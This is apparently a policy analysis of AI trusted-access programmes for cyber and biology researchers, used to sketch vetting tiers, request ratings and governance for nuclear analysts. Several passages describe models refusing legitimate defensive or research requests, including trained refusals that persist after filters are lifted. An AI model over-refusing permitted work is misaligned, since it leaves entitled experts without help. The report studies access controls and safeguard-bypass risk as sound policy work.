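| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filter made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still declined them. OpenAI chose difficult, mostly offensive tasks, so the result doesn't mean that Blue is useless for everyday defence. It does matter for the design of a nuclear tier, because exempting an analyst from a classifier won't help if trained refusal stops the question. The developer will then have to train or adjust a model. Claude might need only a change of filter, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

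### Admission to the cyber programmes

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 because it could not reliably tell defenders from attackers by their requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may want either to fix them or to exploit them. The breakout question is ambiguous in the same way. Demand was also clear. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

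| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, intended use | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security work, intended use | Specialised cyber models for authorised attacks and research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, description of work | Malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
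| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus staff background checks and proof of past work | Authorised break-in tests, attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a registration number and confirm that they protect their accounts. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can point to a public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without such proof can instead show that it has a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently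 and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, one researcher was approved within three hours, and the deciding factor was probably published, attributable work.

Approved users still face many limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier, and in September it told one applicant that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the user's status (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI allows users to run Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and bars them from passing access on to customers. Both companies warn that approved users will still meet some refusals. Anthropic has a form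 for reporting these, and a member of staff reviews each reported block.

Vetted users also accept closer monitoring than ordinary customers. Anthropic stores their data unless their organisation has an exemption. OpenAI caused a dispute in October when it told Blue users that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. A company official later told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI wanted the data only to prevent abuse (*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). Nuclear analysts who work with confidential sources would want such terms settled before applying for access.

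Neither company appears to publish how many people it has admitted. Without the numbers of applications and rejections, outsiders cannot tell how often either company turns away honest applicants.

### Slower progress in biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers access only to organisations, which must show that the research fits their mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. Organisations must give staff a way to report misconduct, name someone to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion.

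This tier covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations that want its most capable biology models have to seek access to GPT-Rosalind separately. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. The arrangement allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI calls the approach conservative and admits that its standard safeguards hinder some legitimate researchers.

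Anthropic has moved more slowly. It is building its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that follows the industry, describes the programme as invite-only. Fable received a narrower filter in August, but the change did not extend to professional research. When Anthropic later offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it had only just enrolled its first participants in the programme. Biologists and chemists with the new subscriptions had to use the weaker Opus models.

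Caution explains some of this delay, since a company cannot withdraw a dangerous biological method once a user has it. But the delay also shows that blocking a whole subject and relying on a future access programme to help the experts can leave them waiting. Fable's biology block took effect on the first day, and most of the people it affected still lacked access months later.

### What vetted users have gained

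The best evidence of benefit comes from counts of software flaws. TensorFeed, a technology site, credits Mythos with finding 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla patched in Firefox in one release cycle. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). If the 75 also took about a month, that is 7.5 to 15 times the usual rate. Microsoft found 16 new flaws in Windows with a system that runs on several models.

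OpenAI reported that in its own work, GPT-6 had by November found at least 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities and produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It said the software's owners had patched all of them. SpecterOps, a security firm and vetted customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

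These results show that strong models help experts, but not how much of the benefit comes from looser safeguards. Palo Alto Networks got a better model and wider permission at about the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same experts the same model with and without the restrictions. OpenAI's completion rates come closer to that comparison, but they count answers rather than useful results. A more permissive model also isn't always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

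### Lost access in August 2026

On 19 August, nine days after OpenAI announced the Blue and Red tiers, approved users began to report that they had lost access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user said they had joined the programme on 11 August and another said they had used it for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning. OpenAI replied that the cause was a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify their identity again.

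OpenAI later explained more fully that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It called this its own error and apologised. The wording suggests that the original checks were faulty and that OpenAI removed access deliberately, whereas many users had assumed that it had lost their records. OpenAI has not said how many people were affected or whether any of them should never have been admitted.

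The remedy made things worse for some users, who reported that the new check rejected them. Two said they could not start it again after three attempts. On 20 August OpenAI still allowed no retries or appeals. It now lets some applicants try again, but support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. The thread doesn't show how many users got back in without trouble, because people who post on a forum are mostly those with problems.

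An interruption like this would matter most to a nuclear analyst during a crisis, when legislators want an estimate within days. The case also shows the drawback of automated vetting, since a rejected user had years of published security work to show a human reviewer but could not reach anyone with the authority to consider it.

### Individuals, small groups and the US government

A researcher without an institution has fewer options. OpenAI gives individuals Blue but not Red, and Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. In April Fouad Matin of OpenAI said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted that the company was limiting initial access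 to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Anthropic has done better on this point. It gave Mythos to a small group of organisations in April, and by October individuals could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Access through other companies' products is less even. In a forum thread called *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the coding tool Cursor learned that only enterprise teams could join through Cursor.

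Cost can also exclude small groups, and both companies have offered some help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits and volunteer software maintainers to apply for subsidised access. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. A small nuclear institute would probably need similar support to run long document searches.

The US government has continued to influence admission since the June restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, and officials still take part in reviewing every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

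Some of these tests would produce odd results in the nuclear field. Government specialists are the easiest analysts to identify, but a programme cautious about intelligence customers would count their employer against them. An academic might fail because the government of the country she lives in could demand her password, which would be a real risk but not her fault. If the NNSA reviewed applications, it would help decide which independent researchers got the best tools for checking American claims about other countries' weapons.

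### What carries over to nuclear analysis

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Nuclear analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of legitimate work | Credited discoveries, certificates, the system owner's permission | Institution, research plan, biosafety controls | Publications, employer or official post |
| Typical result | A patch | A treatment, test or experiment | An estimate or judgement |
| Existing supervision | The system's owner | Institutional safety staff and committees | Strict at the IAEA and in laboratories, often informal elsewhere |
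| If an impostor gets in | Owners can patch some flaws in time | The harm may be irreversible | The harm may be irreversible, but a weapon still needs fissile material |

Account security is the easiest part to carry over to nuclear work. A physical security key costs little and protects a nuclear analyst's account as well as a malware researcher's. Limits on sharing access and prompt reporting of suspected misuse would also work much as they do now.

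Cybersecurity's use of permission is harder to apply to nuclear analysis. A security tester can show that a bank agreed to the test, but nobody can authorise an analyst to study a secret enrichment plant, including the government that built it. Institutional oversight, which biology relies on, would suit the IAEA and national laboratories better than a four-person institute, which may have no safety committee and little reason to create one for work with public documents.

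Results are also harder to check in nuclear analysis than in cybersecurity. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the owner can reproduce it, and anyone can test whether the patch fixed it. An estimate of a country's warheads may remain unconfirmed for decades. An AI developer could instead look at whether an analyst publishes methods and corrects mistakes. The nearest equivalent to a software bug is a documented error in published stockpile figures, and a trusted-access programme for nuclear analysts could count how many of these its members found.

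Another option is to give analysts a model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. A similar nuclear tool could take published figures for stock and capacity and return a range of breakout times with the assumptions listed. Its users would need much less vetting, but it would suit routine calculations better than investigations in which each answer prompts a new question.

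The field's small size is an advantage because staff could check each application themselves. If 2,000 people applied, for example, and each application took three hours to check, three or four employees could do the work in a year. They could read an applicant's publications, telephone a referee and reconsider a mistake, none of which an automated identity check can do. But a few thousand nuclear analysts, unlike cybersecurity companies, probably don't buy enough AI to make a vetting system worth building, so a developer might need a foundation or several governments to share the cost.

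## Who should qualify for nuclear trusted access

A developer deciding whom to admit to a nuclear trusted access programme could use the same checks as the cyber and biology programmes, which mostly look at employers, identity documents and past work. A government that took part might add security clearance or nationality. Each of these checks would turn away some honest analysts, and a well-prepared weapons programme could get its own people past most of them.

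### Six tests and four applicants

Four honest people might apply for nuclear trusted access. The first is an Indonesian inspector who works for the IAEA in Vienna. The second is a freelance analyst in Portugal who sells studies of satellite images to newspapers and research institutes. The third is a disarmament researcher at a French university who has accused her government of exaggerating how hard it is to let inspectors check its warheads. The fourth is a doctoral student in Tehran who is writing a thesis on safeguards at reprocessing plants.

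| Test | Inspector | Imagery analyst | Disarmament researcher | Doctoral student | Whom it might wrongly admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Pass | Fail | Pass | Doubtful | A weapons scientist with a genuine university post |
| Security clearance | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | An insider who has decided to sell secrets |
| Publication record | Fail | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | A weapons scientist who publishes on reactor physics |
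| Sponsorship by a recognised body | Pass | Doubtful | Pass, unless the sponsor is her government | Doubtful | A colleague whom the sponsor barely knows |
| Stated project | Doubtful | Pass | Pass | Pass | Anyone who can write a plausible proposal |
| Nationality (American or close ally) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | A smuggler with the right passport |

A clearance requirement would exclude all four. The French researcher could in theory seek a clearance, but the government she criticises would decide whether to grant it and might then restrict what she published. The inspector's best work is in confidential reports, so he fails the publication test and could describe his project only vaguely. The IAEA could solve both problems by confirming that he works in safeguards. The imagery analyst has the opposite problem because her work is public but unsupervised.

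Nationality is easy to check but is weak evidence of intent. The US order of June 2026 against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have excluded all four applicants. American sanctions may prevent the developer from serving anyone in Iran, including the student. If he moved to Vienna, a fair programme would judge him on the same evidence as his classmates.

Combining tests helps, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose a programme uses four checks, and that an honest applicant has an 80 per cent chance of passing each one and an impostor a 20 per cent chance. If the results are independent of each other, the outcomes are:

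| Rule | Honest applicants admitted | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all four | 41% | 0.2% |
| Pass at least three | 82% | 2.7% |
| Pass at least two | 97% | 18% |

The results of the four checks would not be independent, which weakens the case for requiring applicants to pass three of them. A freelancer without an employer often lacks a sponsor too. A government can give its weapons scientist a real post, publications and a research grant, and he would then pass nearly every check. The checks are therefore better at stopping a lone impostor than at stopping a state, although a state is far more likely to be able to build a nuclear weapon.

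### What to borrow from biology

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a template from a different field. It sorts specialised biology models into four risk levels. It recommends fewer checks for users who only send requests to a hosted model than for those who download it, because the host can monitor how they use it.

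| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The host checks a user's email address or telephone number, and their affiliation, to establish that they are legitimate. Before accepting a reason for access, it also confirms the user's identity by a call or an official document and looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. Only users who need a specific project have to show funding papers or name a colleague who knows their plans.

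A nuclear trusted access programme would run on the developer's computers, so even its most sensitive answers would fall in the right-hand column. All four applicants could probably qualify. The inspector could cite his employer's mission, and the imagery analyst her publications. The student would benefit because the framework has no nationality test and lets a host accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. Carter and Butchello allowed this flexibility because the usual measures of legitimacy favour well-funded, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in poorer countries. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge the evidence.

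The framework would need changes for nuclear work. It grades whole tools, which makes sense for a model that designs only proteins. Claude and ChatGPT answer questions on many subjects, so a developer would have to grade requests instead. The framework's risk factors, such as new experimental data on pathogens, are also specific to biology, so nuclear specialists would have to write new ones.

Affiliation is also weaker evidence in the nuclear field than in biology. A university post is some reassurance to a biology access programme worried mainly about terrorists, but a nuclear access programme has to consider that the university may be helping the state build a weapon. But a would-be bomb-maker still has to obtain fissile material, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also treats as the main bottleneck. That supports lighter checks than biology needs, except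 against a government that already has its own material.

### What to borrow from model testing

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers another group of outsiders, the independent testers who examine a company's unreleased or closed models. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts. It includes a matrix rating how much each type of access, from sending questions to changing a model's parameters, contributes to risks such as theft, stolen passwords and harmful use. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

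Most of the matrix is irrelevant to nuclear analysts, who only need to ask questions and read answers. Hurel and colleagues rate that kind of access among the least risky overall, but high-risk for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They also describe how the complete LLaMA model ended up on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to selected researchers in February 2023. A nuclear trusted access programme should therefore never hand out a model's parameters.

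The matrix also has to be adapted, because it is designed mainly to protect the model from the people given access to it, while a nuclear version would have to protect others from what those people learn. Its three ratings still work if the rows list nuclear requests and the ratings measure how much an answer would help a weapon-maker or saboteur. The security measures need less adaptation, because hardware keys, session records and permissions that expire automatically would suit a nuclear analyst's account as well as a tester's.

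### A possible design

A developer could use those ratings to sort requests into three tiers. Everyone would get ordinary analysis, vetted specialists in verification and the fuel cycle would get somewhat more, and weapon design would stay closed to all users.

| Request | Help to a weapon-maker or saboteur | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate breakout time from published figures | Low | Open to all |
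| Trace a suspected front company's suppliers | Low | Open to all |
| Check a proof or false-alarm rate for warhead verification | Low | Open to all |
| Narrow the capacity range of a suspected enrichment plant | Medium | Middle |
| Find the stock and timing that would give inspectors least warning | Medium | Middle |
| Work out which fake warheads might pass a proposed test | Medium | Middle |
| Reconstruct the guard posts and safety systems of a real site | High | Closed |
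| Design a weapon or improve enrichment equipment | High | Closed |

These ratings are judgements based on public information, and experts with security clearances might change some of them. The hardest boundary to draw concerns nuclear sites. Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters such as a site's layout, partly because a model might fill in what officials have blacked out. If applied broadly, that rule would also stop the imagery analyst from asking whether a new building could be an enrichment hall. A model could discuss what a building is for but refuse to work out how to get into it. Even vetted users would rarely need to know how to get in, and a plant's own security staff could use a private system.

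The inspector might want middle-tier access for planning visits, the imagery analyst for estimating a plant's capacity, and the disarmament researcher for testing whether a verification method detects fakes. The student is the hardest to vet, but he could write most of his thesis with the open tier.

### What the middle tier would add

The middle tier would contain few non-public facts. The published breakout formulas and a spreadsheet are enough to find the stock and timing that give the least warning. Inspectors would be wise to keep that calculation off commercial models anyway. Academics have already published papers on how a fake warhead might deceive a detector.

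Capacity estimates make a better case for trusted access. A model that could reason about the equipment in a suspected plant might narrow the wide range of published figures for North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, and no published source would contain the answer. But a public estimate would help few weapons programmes, since a government knows the capacity of its own plants. The reasoning behind it is more dangerous, because it might explain how to get more out of the equipment. The model could give everyone the estimate and leave out the reasoning.

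Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute's objection to Anthropic's nuclear classifier also applies to trusted access. If the training data contained no nuclear secrets, a trusted-access tier can't reveal any. It would mainly offer speed, persistence and the ability to combine sources. These are valuable to an analyst, but they are hard to restrict when open-weight models offer much of the same.

A more precise classifier could help more people than a trusted access tier. Suppose that 10,000 people ask honest but detailed nuclear questions, that a filter wrongly blocks the same share of each person's requests, and that 1,600 of them join a tier with no wrongful blocks. If everyone asks equally often, wrongful blocks fall by 16 per cent. If members ask five times as often as the others, wrongful blocks fall by about half. A classifier that made half as many mistakes would match that larger reduction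 without checking anyone's identity, and it would also help the student and people who never apply. Anthropic's narrower biology filter suggests that improvements of this size are possible.

A trusted access tier would still need a good classifier. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes trusted access for cybersecurity researchers, points out that a developer must first be able to recognise dual-use requests accurately. If the classifier mistook a treaty question for a dual-use one, members of the tier would get an answer and everyone else would be refused.

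Developers may be able to vary access by user without relying on a filter. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that isolates selected subjects within a model, so that the developer can give them to some users and withhold them from others. The researchers tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters. Their largest model had 5 billion, which is small by commercial standards. Nuclear physics is also too broad to withhold, because reactor engineers and medical students need it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own is difficult to identify, so a narrower module might be hard to define.

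A classifier can't tell an inspector from a weapons official who types the same words. This supports a small trusted-access tier, limited to questions where identity changes the right answer. A developer could also offer registration that unlocks no extra answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends registration and monitoring for more capable models so that an identifiable person is accountable for their use. In return for registering, a nuclear analyst could have a staff member read the conversation before the company suspends the account. An impostor would gain little from registering, so the checks could be light.

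### Who should decide

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Independence | Appeal | Acceptability abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Knows the model, usually not the nuclear field | No arsenal to defend, but exposed to government pressure | Quick if staff can reverse decisions | Moderate at best |
| National agency such as the NNSA | Excellent on weapons | Low when applicants study its own arsenal | Reasons may be secret | Low outside allied countries |
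| IAEA | Excellent on safeguards, less on warheads | Answers to its member states | It would have to create a procedure | High for its own staff, disputed for others |
| Institute of Nuclear Materials Management | Strong, from practising specialists | Moderate, since many specialists work for governments | A committee of peers | Moderate, because it is based in the United States |
| Independent panel | Depends on its members | High if its funding is secure | Can give written reasons | Potentially the highest |

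None of these has all the necessary knowledge. At its February 2026 meeting, the Federation of American Scientists heard repeatedly that officials often don't understand what current models can do, while developers often don't understand nuclear operations. The discussion concerned military command, but the same gap would affect decisions about analysts' access. Case Lackner and Kara found few people with expertise in both fields.

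A national agency could vet people more thoroughly than a company, but some users might trust it less. Staff at American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello they were confident that their laboratories could host biology models and check users. Another interviewee doubted that an American laboratory's platform would suit tools meant for users around the world. If the IAEA did the vetting and approved the French researcher, France could complain that the agency was endorsing a critic. If the IAEA rejected her, she could say that a member state had influenced the decision.

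The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional association for people who account for and protect nuclear material, could judge whether an applicant knows the field. It would have more trouble judging whether the applicant was secretly working for a weapons programme, because its members are not investigators. It might also struggle to assess people who research smuggling, because their skills lie in analysing company records.

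RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the June order, asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. It also warns that governments can more easily pressure companies that negotiate access separately, and that a shared standard would help companies resist. That favours a single independent panel serving several developers. Analysts would apply once instead of three times, although a mistaken rejection would then shut them out of every developer the panel serves.

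The work could be split between the panel, which would publish the criteria and hear appeals, and developers, who would check identities and protect accounts. The IAEA would vouch only for its own staff. A national agency could object to an applicant, but it would have to explain its objection to a panel member with a security clearance. Developers would probably insist on making the final decision because they are legally responsible for their models, so they should at least publish how often they overrule the panel.

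### Insiders, spies and licensed critics

Some of the worst leaks of nuclear secrets came from people with legitimate access. A test based on where applicants work would have admitted both Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, and A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs that Pakistan's programme used.

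The best reply is that the middle tier would have no such designs to steal, provided the developer makes no exceptions to the closed tier. Monitoring would add some protection. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought even the number and pattern of a user's requests could reveal unusual behaviour. But a patient insider would make only requests that his job would explain, so the developer should assume that some members are dishonest when deciding what to unlock.

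Foreign intelligence services would also want the list of members so they could choose whom to hack or recruit. Members' questions might be more useful than their names because the questions would show which sites they suspected. Attackers already target trusted connections of this kind. In one case that Hurel and colleagues describe, thieves stole the digital keys of an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, then used them to copy large amounts of customer data.

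Joining a list would reveal little about the imagery analyst, who publishes under her own name, but the inspector and the student have more to lose. The panel could reduce the risk by keeping the names itself and giving the developer only a certificate that an anonymous account had passed its checks. It could also delete identity documents after checking them and let membership lapse after a year. Anonymity would make it harder to spot one person using several accounts, so the panel would need a way to link that person's accounts when the developer reported suspected misuse.

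The French researcher might worry less about foreign spies than about her own government. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists feel the same about biology platforms, because revealing their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. The researcher might also soften her criticism, unasked, to keep her access. The panel could promise never to consider an applicant's published conclusions, give written reasons for every removal and leave access in place during an appeal. These protections would not help much if she could not do her work without trusted access. If the open tier covers nearly all her work, losing her membership would be an inconvenience, and she would have less reason to stay quiet.
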